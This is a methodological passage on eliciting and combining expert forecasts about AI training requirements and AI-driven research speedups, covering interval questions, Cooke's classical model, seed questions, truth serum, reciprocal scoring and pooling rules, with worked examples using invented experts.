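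The main evidence comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010). In three studies, 79 specialists estimated either rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. On average, their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this much better than earlier results, but the earlier studies used different people and questions. The second and third studies, with 58 participants, are more informative because they compared the four-step question with one that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by a moderate amount (0.61 standard deviations), though the 95% interval for the effect ran from almost nothing (0.04) to very large (1.18).

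Asking for the bounds first has less support. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that people were less overconfident when they gave the two ends of a range separately than when they gave the range all at once. That supports thinking about each end, but it doesn't show that the best guess should come afterwards. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested the order in three experiments with 550 people. Giving the best guess last rarely made it significantly more accurate, and the order didn't affect how well calibrated the ranges were. Asking for the bounds first takes no extra effort, but a team shouldn't expect much from it.

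The method leaves each expert with a different confidence level, so the analyst has to rescale the ranges before anyone can compare them. Hemming and colleagues use a simple rule. If *B* is the best guess, *U* the highest value, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the standard level, usually 80% or 90%, then

rescaled upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

and the lower bound moves the same way in the other direction. They chose the rule for its simplicity, and experts can correct the result in the second round if it doesn't match their beliefs.

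### Anchors and logarithmic scales

The rescaling rule needs to use logarithms for training requirements. Suppose an expert gives a lowest factor of 3, a highest of 300 and a best guess of 30, with 60% confidence in the range. Rescaling to 80% on an ordinary scale gives a range from −6 to 390, and a negative factor is meaningless. Rescaling the logarithms gives a range from about 1.4 to about 650. Even that may be too narrow, since the 80% range for a bell-shaped belief on a logarithmic scale would reach about 1,000.

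The answer form should use a logarithmic scale too, with equal spaces between 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. On an ordinary slider from 1 to 10 million, every answer below 100,000 falls in the first 1% of the line, so 30 and 3,000 would be at almost the same point. The ends of any scale also suggest what the team considers reasonable, so experts should be able to type a number outside it.

It is hard to tell how strongly anchoring affects specialists in practice. In a small test, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false values and reasons. The expert objected to all three, which the researchers took as a sign that the review process worked. For one step of an attack, they had changed their best estimate of 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. That could be the expert's independent opinion, or seeing the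 false figure could have raised it from something nearer 50%. The expert had also been warned that some values might be false, which people in an ordinary study are not.

Interviewers can avoid suggesting a number by varying the starting point. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a procedure designed to reduce anchoring and overconfidence, in which people repeatedly judge which of two values is closer to the truth. It takes longer than asking for an estimate directly, so it probably suits one or two central questions better than a long questionnaire.

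### IDEA in an AI risk study

The cybersecurity experts in Murray and colleagues' December 2025 study followed the IDEA protocol. Each question defined the imaginary AI's capability by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. This meant the AI would succeed at that task more than nine times in ten, manage easier ones too, and usually fail at harder ones. The experts were also supposed to infer what such an AI could do beyond the skills in the task.

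For each quantity, the experts considered about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The team could then draw a curve through the five answers and read off the risk for an AI between two of the levels. The ransomware scenario had ten quantities, so five levels required 50 answers per round, each with four numbers and written reasons. Murray and colleagues reduced the work by skipping any step of the attack that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

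The experts worked in their own time, with simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting. Between the rounds they met online, where superforecasters led the discussion, questioned the experts' reasons and focused on the quantities with the most disagreement. Before the second round, each expert received a summary of what the group had said.

The experts' answers varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one. The answers also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who respected the others' knowledge might. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A facilitator can use a low correlation to decide whom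 to question more closely, though it doesn't prove overconfidence, because the outlier may be right.

The same design could work for training requirements. Instead of asking for the factor, the team would name five factors, from 10 to 100,000, and ask how likely each is to be enough for an automated coder. Every answer would lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities shouldn't fall as the factor rises, so mistakes would be easy to spot. But the five factors would become anchors. The AI Impacts survey also got much later dates from questions with fixed years, so it would be worth trying both forms.

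### Forethought's interviews

An interview can explore a hypothetical in more depth than a questionnaire, as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) shows. In March 2024, the interviewers spoke to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, whom they knew through professional contacts. They asked the researchers to imagine that each employee at their company gets 30 AI copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much mental work. In this scenario, the computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on separate hardware.

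The interviewer began with something the researcher knew well, a project of at least a month that they had worked on themselves. How long would it have taken in the scenario, and what would have stopped it from going faster? Only then did the interviewer ask about AI progress as a whole: how long would it take to achieve the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years? Some researchers chose other periods. Dividing the normal time by the time in the scenario gives these speedups:

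| Researcher | Own project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Another period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 1.5× | 2× to 2.5× | 3× (30 years) |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | No estimate | No estimate | 3.3× (5 years) |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, perhaps much more | No estimate | No estimate | 20× (60 years) |
| 4 | 10× | 10× | 2.5× to 3.3× | No estimate |
| 5 | No estimate | 3× | 5× to 10× | No estimate |

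Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times faster, which leaves out the first researcher's 1.5×. The summary also omits a disagreement about whether the speedup would grow or shrink over time. The first and fifth researchers expected a larger speedup over ten years of progress than over three, while the fourth expected a much smaller one. By the fourth researcher's figures, the first three years of progress would take less than four months, but the next seven would come only about 2 or 2.5 times as fast as usual.

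Starting with a real project makes researchers think about actual delays, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. It may also anchor their later estimates. The first and fourth researchers gave the same speedup for three years of progress as for their own project. They may have considered the second estimate separately or just repeated the first.

The interviewers also asked about particular improvements, such as experiments without bugs or better choices of project. The third researcher thought that better priorities alone could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, but estimated the overall speedup at 20×. The fifth thought that three years of progress would take one year and ten years of progress "1 or 2 years". If the ten years took only one, the last seven would have to take no time at all. Such conflicts are normal when people think aloud, but the script had no step for pointing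 them out and inviting a revision. It also had no question about probabilities, so nobody can tell whether "2× to 10×" was a 50% range or a 95% one.

Several researchers objected to the premise that the supply of computing power would follow its old trend, because a company with so much labour would use it to earn money, design better chips and get more computing power. One thought it very unlikely that AI would match people in every skill and differ only in speed. Others asked what was happening outside the company. Another objection was that a "bug" could mean either a coding error or a whole experiment that answers the wrong question, and removing the second kind would save much more time.

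A team can respond to such objections by changing the scenario or by asking experts to accept it for the sake of argument, but it should record the objections either way. An expert who thinks the supply of computing power can't stay on trend may give a high speedup because they have dropped that condition without saying so. Forethought's five answers aren't enough to establish how fast progress would be, particularly as Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. But they show what a good interviewer can find out before a team fixes the wording of a larger study.

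### From three answers to a curve

To get a full distribution, the team has to know exactly what each number means. The four-step question doesn't define "best guess". *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* explains that the other common format ties the bounds to fixed quantiles and often treats the best estimate as the median. Many experts find this format harder, so the team can use the four steps to prompt their thinking and then help them convert their answers to quantiles.

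Suppose three experts, A, B and C, have done this for the question about GPT-6.2 Astra. Each gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the factor by which effective compute must grow to produce an automated coder, assuming some increase would be enough.

| Expert | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance that the factor is above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30 | 300 | 0.6% |
| B | 20 | 100 | 500 | 0.9% |
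| C | 10 | 10,000 | 10 million | 71% |

The experts didn't give the last column. The team calculates it by fitting a curve to each person's answers. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), A's three answers are 0.48, 1.48 and 2.48. They are evenly spaced, so a bell-shaped curve can pass through all of them. Its median is 1.48. In a bell-shaped curve the 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so

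standard deviation = (2.48 − 1.48) / 1.645 ≈ 0.61

A factor of 1,000 is 3 on this scale, which is (3 − 1.48) / 0.61 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations above the median. The chance of a higher value is about 0.6%.

While the reasons are still fresh, the team should tell A what the answers imply: "Your answers give only about a 1 in 160 chance that it takes more than 1,000 times the effective compute. Do you believe that?" *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) argues that such feedback during the elicitation can improve its quality. Interactive software can show the curve immediately. If A thinks the chance is more like 5%, the 95% quantile should be 1,000 instead of 300. The answers are then no longer evenly spaced, so the team needs a lopsided curve.

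The same fit shows why A has to know that the middle number is a median. The curve's median is 30, its average is about 80 because a few very large values pull it up, and its most likely value is about 4. An expert could reasonably call any of the three a best guess.

The 0.6% also depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody asked A about. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, fits the same three answers but gives about 1.9%. If a decision depends on whether the factor is above 1,000, the team should ask about that directly.

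## Testing calibration when the true answer is never observed

Nobody will ever observe the training requirement for an automated coder, so a study team can't score its experts' estimates of it. The team can score the experts on questions whose answers can be checked, but this helps only if experts who do well on those questions also do well at estimating the training requirement.

### Cooke's classical model

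The best-known way of scoring experts is part of Cooke's elicitation method, also called the classical model. Experts answer seed questions in the same form as the real question, and the study team knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon know them. Experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall below the 5% quantile for 5% of the seed questions, in each of the two middle intervals for 45%, and above the 95% quantile for 5%.

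Suppose A, B and C, the invented experts who gave quantiles for the automated coder, also answer 20 seed questions. The table shows how many of the true values fell in each interval.

| Expert | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |

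The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would, by bad luck, match the expected counts no better than this. To calculate it, the team first measures the mismatch by relative entropy:

*D* = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, *p* is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. *D* is zero when the shares match. With *N* seeds, 2*N* × *D* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the area under that distribution's curve beyond the expert's value of 2*N* × *D*.

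C's shares are 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, so

*D* = 2 × 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 2 × 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.45) ≈ 0.154

Multiplying by 40 gives 6.15, and a chi-square variable exceeds 6.15 about 10% of the time. The same steps give 25.2 for B, which a well-calibrated expert would reach about once in 70,000 sets of seeds.

Analysts often treat a score above 0.05 as acceptable, so C passes, even though six of the 20 true values lay outside its 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about 1% of the time. C does better on the score than on this count because the score covers every kind of mismatch, including medians that are always too high or too low, and C's medians are fine. A team that worries mainly about overconfidence should also count the misses, provided it decides to do so before it sees the answers.

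Small differences between scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two imaginary experts who give identical ranges for ten seeds. One of them also gets four medians exactly right, yet scores 0.39 against the other's 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it. Nobody can score more than 0.83 with ten seeds, since a perfect score would require exactly 5% of the true values, or half of one value, to fall below the 5% quantile. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation for so few seeds. It is tolerable for C's 20 seeds, where the exact chance is about 9%.

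The same miscalibration also gets a lower score when there are more seeds, because it is less likely to be due to chance. If C's proportions stayed the same over 40 seeds, the score would be 0.006 instead of 0.10. A team can therefore compare two experts' scores only if both experts answered the same number of seeds, or after adjusting for the difference.

Real experts often do as badly as B. Hanea and Nane plot the scores of 322 people from studies before 2006, and 73% of them scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that, in 33 later applications, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, Cooke's term for well calibrated.

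### The information score

Cooke also rewards informative answers by adding an information score, which measures how much an expert's distribution differs from an even spread over all the plausible values.

The analyst takes the range from the panel's lowest 5% quantile to its highest 95% quantile (including the true value, if the question is a seed) and usually extends it by 10% at each end. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use a logarithmic scale when the answers span more than four orders of magnitude. Then

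information = Σ *f* × ln(*f*/*r*)

where *f* is the probability that the expert put in an interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05) and *r* is the fraction of the whole range that the interval takes up. The expert's overall score is the average over the seeds, but the formula also works for the real question, since it doesn't need the truth.

For the automated coder, the panel's answers range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 million, and the extension widens this range to 7.8 orders of magnitude. Expert A put 45% of the probability between 30 and 300, which spans one order of magnitude, so *r* for that interval is about 0.13. The full calculation gives information scores of 0.98 for A, 1.26 for B and 0.06 for C. B's answer is the most informative on the panel but by far the worst calibrated, a combination that indicates overconfidence.

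An expert's information score depends on who else is on the panel. If C dropped out, the range would shrink to cover only A's and B's answers, and A's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.08 even though A's answers hadn't changed. The score also depends on how an expert distributes probability, not just on how far apart their answers are. In Hanea and Nane's example, an expert who answers 15%, 17% and 75% scores about the same as one who answers 40%, 50% and 60%, because the first expert put nearly half the probability between 15% and 17%.

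The classical model weights each expert in the combined answer by the product of their calibration and information scores. Calibration affects the weights more because it varies far more between experts. A's calibration score is about 70,000 times B's, while B's information score on the automated coder is only 1.3 times A's.

### Finding seeds for training requirements

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that come from the same field as the real question and whose answers nobody knows yet. If there aren't enough, a team can use past results that the experts haven't seen or future results from a neighbouring field, with past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort. The seeds should make experts weigh several uncertainties at once, as the real question does, instead of testing their memory. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35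 real questions. They also suggest that a couple of specialists help write the seeds, though those specialists can't then join the panel.

For training requirements, an obvious seed question is how many FLOP a developer used to train a recent model whose compute is undisclosed. The team could score the answers once the developer discloses the figure and an auditor confirms it. The answers would be in the right unit, and plausible ones span orders of magnitude. But the question tests knowledge of a company's budget and chips rather than of how capability depends on training. The developer's staff may also know the answer, so the team would have to exclude them or give them a different seed question.

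A held-out scaling experiment comes much closer. The team trains one recipe at five sizes, shows the experts how the three smallest models scored on a benchmark, and asks how many times the third model's compute it took to match the fifth model's score. The team knows the answer, which is a real training requirement with the algorithms held fixed. But an affordable experiment might extrapolate only a hundredfold, between small models, and an expert can do well by drawing a smooth curve through three points. Success on that task is little evidence of whether the curve continues through another factor of 10,000.

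Unpublished benchmark scores are the easiest seeds to collect. An evaluator about to release results for a new model can let the study team question experts about them first. But these questions don't involve compute, and their answers can't span orders of magnitude.

Many seeds about AI also depend on the same events, but the calibration score assumes that seeds are independent. If they are, a well-calibrated expert will see five or more of 20 true values land above the 95% quantile only about once in 400 times. If five of the seeds are benchmark scores that all jump when one new training method works, this can happen once in 20 times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that language models beat expectations on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. A team that used those three benchmarks as seeds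 would have had closer to one observation than to three. It is better to take a few seeds from each of several sources, such as scaling experiments on text, images and games, than to take 20 from one leaderboard.

### Checking answers against each other

Some errors can be detected without knowing the true answer, because a person's answers contradict each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), participants gave five quantiles for each of ten quantities. The team excluded 72 of the 1,479 participants, about 5%, for putting the quantiles in an impossible order on at least two questions. These participants were paid members of the public, but specialists also gave inconsistent answers about economic growth in the existential risk tournament.

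The more useful checks compare answers to several questions. A's median factor for the automated coder is 30. Suppose A also expects effective compute to grow 50× a year and gives 2031 as the median date. At that growth rate, a factor of 30 takes about ten months from November 2026, so the coder should arrive in 2027. A may expect a long delay for some other reason, or may never have connected the questions. Medians of related quantities needn't fit together exactly, but a gap of more than three years is worth asking A about.

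Coherence is still a weak test, because an expert can give perfectly consistent answers while wrongly believing that the factor is 2 or that it is 10 billion.

### Conditional questions that resolve soon

A and C disagree greatly about how much effective compute the automated coder needs, so the team can look for a question about the near future on which they also disagree. It might ask: *If a developer releases a model by the end of 2027 that used at least ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute, what share of a private set of software tasks will it complete?* If A expects 80% and C expects 50%, the result will be some evidence about which of them better understands how coding ability grows. If nobody releases such a model, the team discards the question.

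Such a question doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. A forecaster may expect more deaths if the government mandates masks than if it doesn't, even while believing that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when the epidemic is bad. Similarly, a developer is more likely to use ten times as much compute to train a model if its small trials went well. The released model may then do better than one trained on the same compute with an ordinary recipe.

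Their solution is to have forecasters imagine that the government imposes the policy at once and everything else stays the same. This isolates the causal effect, but it makes the question hypothetical again, so nobody can score the answers. A study team can get forecasts that both isolate the causal effect and can be scored only where it controls the experiment. It can train small models itself, randomly assign the amount of compute for each, and have experts forecast the results before the runs finish.

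The team also has to judge whether the near-term result bears on the distant question. A and C might agree that the model will complete 65% of the tasks and still disagree about the automated coder. The team should therefore ask each expert how probable the automated coder would be given a high result and given a low one. If the two probabilities are the same, the expert considers the result irrelevant, and their score on it is little evidence of how well they forecast the automated coder.

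### Rewards based on other people's answers

Another approach pays experts according to what other experts say. It needs no true answer, so it works for any hypothetical.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) uses two questions: what do you think, and how do you expect others to answer? An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

points for answer *k* = ln(actual share choosing *k* / average predicted share)

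The average prediction is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of a large group say that the automated coder needs more than 10,000 times the compute, although everyone predicted 15%. Those who chose that answer get ln(30/15) ≈ 0.69 points. If 50% choose "100 to 10,000" and everyone predicted 60%, those who chose it get ln(50/60) ≈ −0.18. A second term rewards people for predicting the distribution of answers accurately.

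The formula relies on people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. Someone who holds a view should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate its popularity. If everyone else answers honestly, reporting that view gives the highest expected score.

The largest supporting experiments are in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017). In one, 3,854 people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would average 50% tails. The control group reported 43%, and a group told about a truth-detecting score, with a bonus for the top third, reported 47%. In a similar experiment with dice, people told about the score were also more honest, though not fully.

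It isn't clear that the formula caused the improvement. In the dice experiment, some participants saw how many points each answer would earn, while others knew only that an algorithm was checking them. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the threat of detection may have been enough.

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) randomly assigned 877 people to the truth serum, the truth serum with part of the bonus paid halfway through, or ordinary payment. Those under the truth serum admitted to fewer socially undesirable attitudes, although they should have admitted to more if the method worked, as the researchers expected. Paying part of the bonus early didn't help. The study was the second registered report, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection, to cast doubt on the method.

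Even if the truth serum works, it would be of limited use here. These experiments test whether people honestly report something they already know, such as a coin flip or an attitude. Experts on training requirements mostly have no reason to lie, but they don't know the answer. The method also works better with more respondents, and elicitation panels are small.

Reciprocal scoring targets accuracy more directly. The organisers divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary scoring for subjects such as long-range scenarios.

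Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested whether rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers works as well as rewarding them for predicting outcomes. They used questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil whose answers would be known within a few weeks. They told one random group that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100, and another that the five closest to a panel of superforecasters would win it. They told a control group that the winners would be chosen at random. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored on the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the control group. Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' answers thus seems to motivate them about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes.

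That result concerns the medians people gave. When the team scored all five quantiles, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51). These scores don't show which group's ranges were better calibrated, because the team added up the squared distance of each quantile from the truth, and that measure favours narrow ranges. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a day that turns out to be 75, for a total error of 1,125. A forecaster who claimed certainty by answering 80 five times would have had an error of 125.

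The conditions were also favourable. The subjects had plenty of fresh public data, and the reciprocal group was trying to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, who did considerably better than the public. Experts asked about training requirements would be trying to predict the answers of people who may all be wrong.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose an expert privately thinks that the automated coder needs a factor of 10,000 but expects the other group's median to be 300, because everyone has read the same optimistic forecast. To win the prize, the expert should answer 300. In the theoretical model behind reciprocal scoring, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect from others. If the prize matters three times as much to this expert as the truth, the answer (averaged on a logarithmic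 scale) is about 720. The model rules out this outcome with the assumption that each person has independent, unbiased evidence and no other clue to what the rest will say, so that their best guess about the others is their own estimate. That assumption doesn't hold in a field where everyone reads the same few forecasts.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. This outcome disappears if at least one of them always does the work, the others know this, and they expect careful people to reach the same number. The researchers rely on recruiting people with excellent records to guard against shared bias, since a forecaster has no reason to expect a biased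 answer from them. But nobody has a record of predicting training requirements, so this defence assumes that people who did well on other questions will also do well on this one.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages experts from using what only they know. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding some piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A team of ten is more realistic for a panel on large training runs, and the chance is then 35%. It may be close to 100% for an unpublished result from inside a company, and laboratory staff are on the panel because they know such things.

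Agreement under reciprocal scoring is weak evidence for the same reason. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and their forecasts converged, but they were being paid to converge. A team studying training requirements could use reciprocal scoring to make people take the task seriously, but it should collect each expert's own estimate separately and publish that one. Comparing the two numbers shows which experts think the field is wrong and in which direction.

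### Does skill on seeds carry over?

Every method except the coherence checks depends on whether experts' performance on seed questions predicts their performance on the real questions. Hanea and Nane describe this link as one of the main assumptions of the classical model.

The best evidence in favour is that skill carries over from some seeds to others. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke took 33 studies, scored the experts on 80% of the seeds in each, and used the scores to combine their answers to the remaining 20%. Judged by the product of calibration and information, this beat a plain average of the experts in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. The weighted combination did better because it was about twice as informative as the plain average, although its calibration score was only around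 three quarters as high. The best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst one's. Ignoring such large differences because the seeds are imperfect seems hard to justify.

But the seed questions that Colson and Cooke held back came from the same sets as the ones they used for scoring. They acknowledge that a true test would require observing the real quantities, which is rarely possible. The real questions differ systematically from the seeds in at least one way, because somebody could find out the answers to the seeds.

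There is evidence that being good at one kind of estimation question doesn't make someone good at another. Cooke and two colleagues reported in 1988 that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field. That counts against METR's use of general-knowledge questions to check its forecasters, though METR had little else available. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Hanea and Nane conclude that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the real question.

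Experts who do well on short-term forecasts may also not do well on long-term ones. *Long-term forecasts for energy commodities price* (2019) describes a study that collected both kinds of forecast for oil and gas prices and used the short-term ones to judge the experts' quality. It also warns that statistical relationships that hold in the short term often fail later, as politics and technology change the economy. An expert could predict next year's prices well by relying on those relationships. Similarly, someone who has predicted AI benchmark results well by extending recent trends may have no particular insight into a training run a thousand times larger.

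The doubts apply more to good scores than to bad ones. B's 90% ranges missed 11 of 20 answers to questions that were easier than the one about the automated coder, and B is unlikely to be less overconfident on a harder question, so there is good reason to distrust B's range of 20 to 500. A's perfect score is a much weaker reason to trust A's range of 3 to 300, since A may know the near future well and be guessing about the rest. C also passed, but C's median is more than 300 times A's, so they can't both be close to the true answer.

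A team can test part of this by choosing seed questions at increasing distances. In the scaling experiments, some questions could extrapolate compute threefold, others thirtyfold and others three-hundredfold. If A's 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten at the first distance, eight in ten at the second and six in ten at the third, A's range for the automated coder is probably much too narrow. If they contain it about nine times in ten at all three, the team has some evidence that A knows how fast uncertainty should grow with distance, at least over the distances that are practical to test. The team would need about 20 questions at each distance to tell these cases apart with any confidence, which is more than most experts will answer in a day.

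## Weighting and combining the answers

Experts A, B and C gave median factors of 30, 100 and 10,000 for the automated coder. Combining these into one figure with ordinary averages gives very different results. The median is 100, the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 310, and the arithmetic mean is about 3,400. Weighting the experts by their scores gives about 30.

The choice of average can matter more than recruiting another expert. If D joins the panel with a median of 1,000, the geometric mean rises from 310 to about 420 and the arithmetic mean falls from 3,400 to 2,800. The panel's median, taken halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, rises from 100 to about 320. The largest of these changes is roughly threefold, while switching from the median to the arithmetic mean changes the original panel's answer 34-fold.

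### The rules

The experts gave whole distributions, so the team can combine those instead of just the medians. The most common method is the linear pool, which averages probabilities. For each value *x*, the team averages the experts' probabilities that the factor is below *x*:

*F*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *Fᵢ*(*x*)

The weights *wᵢ* add up to one, so three equally weighted experts each get a third. The pooled distribution is wide when experts disagree because it keeps everyone's extreme values. But an outlier, however extreme, can affect only their own share of the probability.

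Quantile averaging works the other way round. The team averages the experts' 5% quantiles, then their medians, then their 95% quantiles:

*Q*(*p*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *Qᵢ*(*p*)

Averaging the experts' quantiles on a logarithmic scale gives a combined median equal to the geometric mean of their medians. Averaging on an ordinary scale instead lets one expert with a huge upper quantile dominate the result.

The logarithmic pool takes a geometric mean of the heights of the experts' curves (their densities) at each value, then rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

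*f*(*x*) ∝ Π *fᵢ*(*x*)^*wᵢ*

If one expert thinks a value is almost impossible, the combined curve is also very low at that value, so its probability is concentrated on values that every expert finds plausible.

A team can also take the middle expert's answer at each quantile. This resists outliers, but it can discard a minority view completely.

Performance weighting is a linear pool that uses the classical model's weights. Each expert's weight is their calibration times their information, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke explains that the theory requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seeds. Some set it low enough to keep every expert, which Cooke considers inconsistent with the theory but concedes has worked well.

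### The panel's combined results

The table applies these rules to the three experts, using the bell-shaped curves on a logarithmic scale that the team fitted to their answers.

| Rule | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance that the factor is above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 5.5 | 110 | 780,000 | 24% |
| Average quantiles, logarithmic scale | 8.4 | 310 | 11,000 | 30% |
| Average quantiles, ordinary scale | 11 | 3,400 | 3.3 million | 62% |
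| Median of the quantiles | 10 | 100 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.5 | 80 | 760 | 3% |
| Performance weights | 3 | 30 | 320 | 1% |

The same three answers can thus give anywhere from a 1% to a 62% chance that the coder needs more than 1,000 times the effective compute. The median of the quantiles gives a reasonable central value, but its upper limit of 500 comes entirely from B, and C's view has no effect on it. The logarithmic pool gives more weight to narrow curves, so its result is close to B's, and B was the worst calibrated of the three.

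These figures assume that some increase would be enough. If the experts also gave a probability of "never", the team should average those probabilities separately, then weight each expert's remaining distribution by one minus their probability of "never". For example, if A and B say 5% and C says 40%, the pooled probability of "never" is about 17%, and C's share of the remaining distribution is 0.6 / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.6) = 24% instead of a third.

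Performance weights are the most lopsided, with A getting about 99% of the weight. A's calibration of 1 and information of 0.98 multiply to 0.98. C's scores of 0.10 and 0.06 multiply to 0.006, and B's product is close to zero even without a cut-off.

Good calibration explains only part of A's lead. If A had scored 0.10 on calibration like C, A would still get about 94% of the weight, because A's range for the automated coder is much narrower. This rewards A for being confident about the one question whose answer nobody can check. The alternative is to use each expert's average information score on the seeds. If A and C were equally informative there, A would get about 90% of the weight and C about 10%. The median would hardly change, but the 95% quantile would rise from 320 to about 7,400.

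### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Quantile averaging is popular because it is simple and gives a bell-shaped curve whenever every expert's curve is bell-shaped. A linear pool can have several peaks even then, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates with two experts. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the two methods give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. It also presents evidence for averaging quantiles from professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

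The extra variance in a linear pool comes from disagreement. With equal weights,

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, this is 1.29 + 1.18 = 2.47 for the panel, so nearly half the variance comes from the distance between the experts. Averaging quantiles gives a variance of only 0.91. It would still be 0.91 if C's answers were all a million times higher, because the method averages the widths of the ranges and ignores how far apart they are. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an extreme example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, which overlaps with neither.

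In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022), Cooke compared the methods on the seed questions from 49 studies. The averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with two for the equally weighted linear pool. The averaged quantiles were about twice as informative, but this is of little use if the ranges are wrong.

The better method depends on whether the individual experts are overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that linearly pooling well-calibrated forecasts gives a distribution that is too wide, and that averaging the quantiles of overconfident ones can give one that is too narrow. It proposes a compromise between the two methods. But most experts are poorly calibrated even on seed questions, and questions about training requirements are probably harder, so a linear pool is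 the safer default.

People who combine single probabilities have a similar argument about the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to a logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors the ordinary average for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. The case for the logarithmic pool in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is that it gives substantial weight to experts' very low probabilities.

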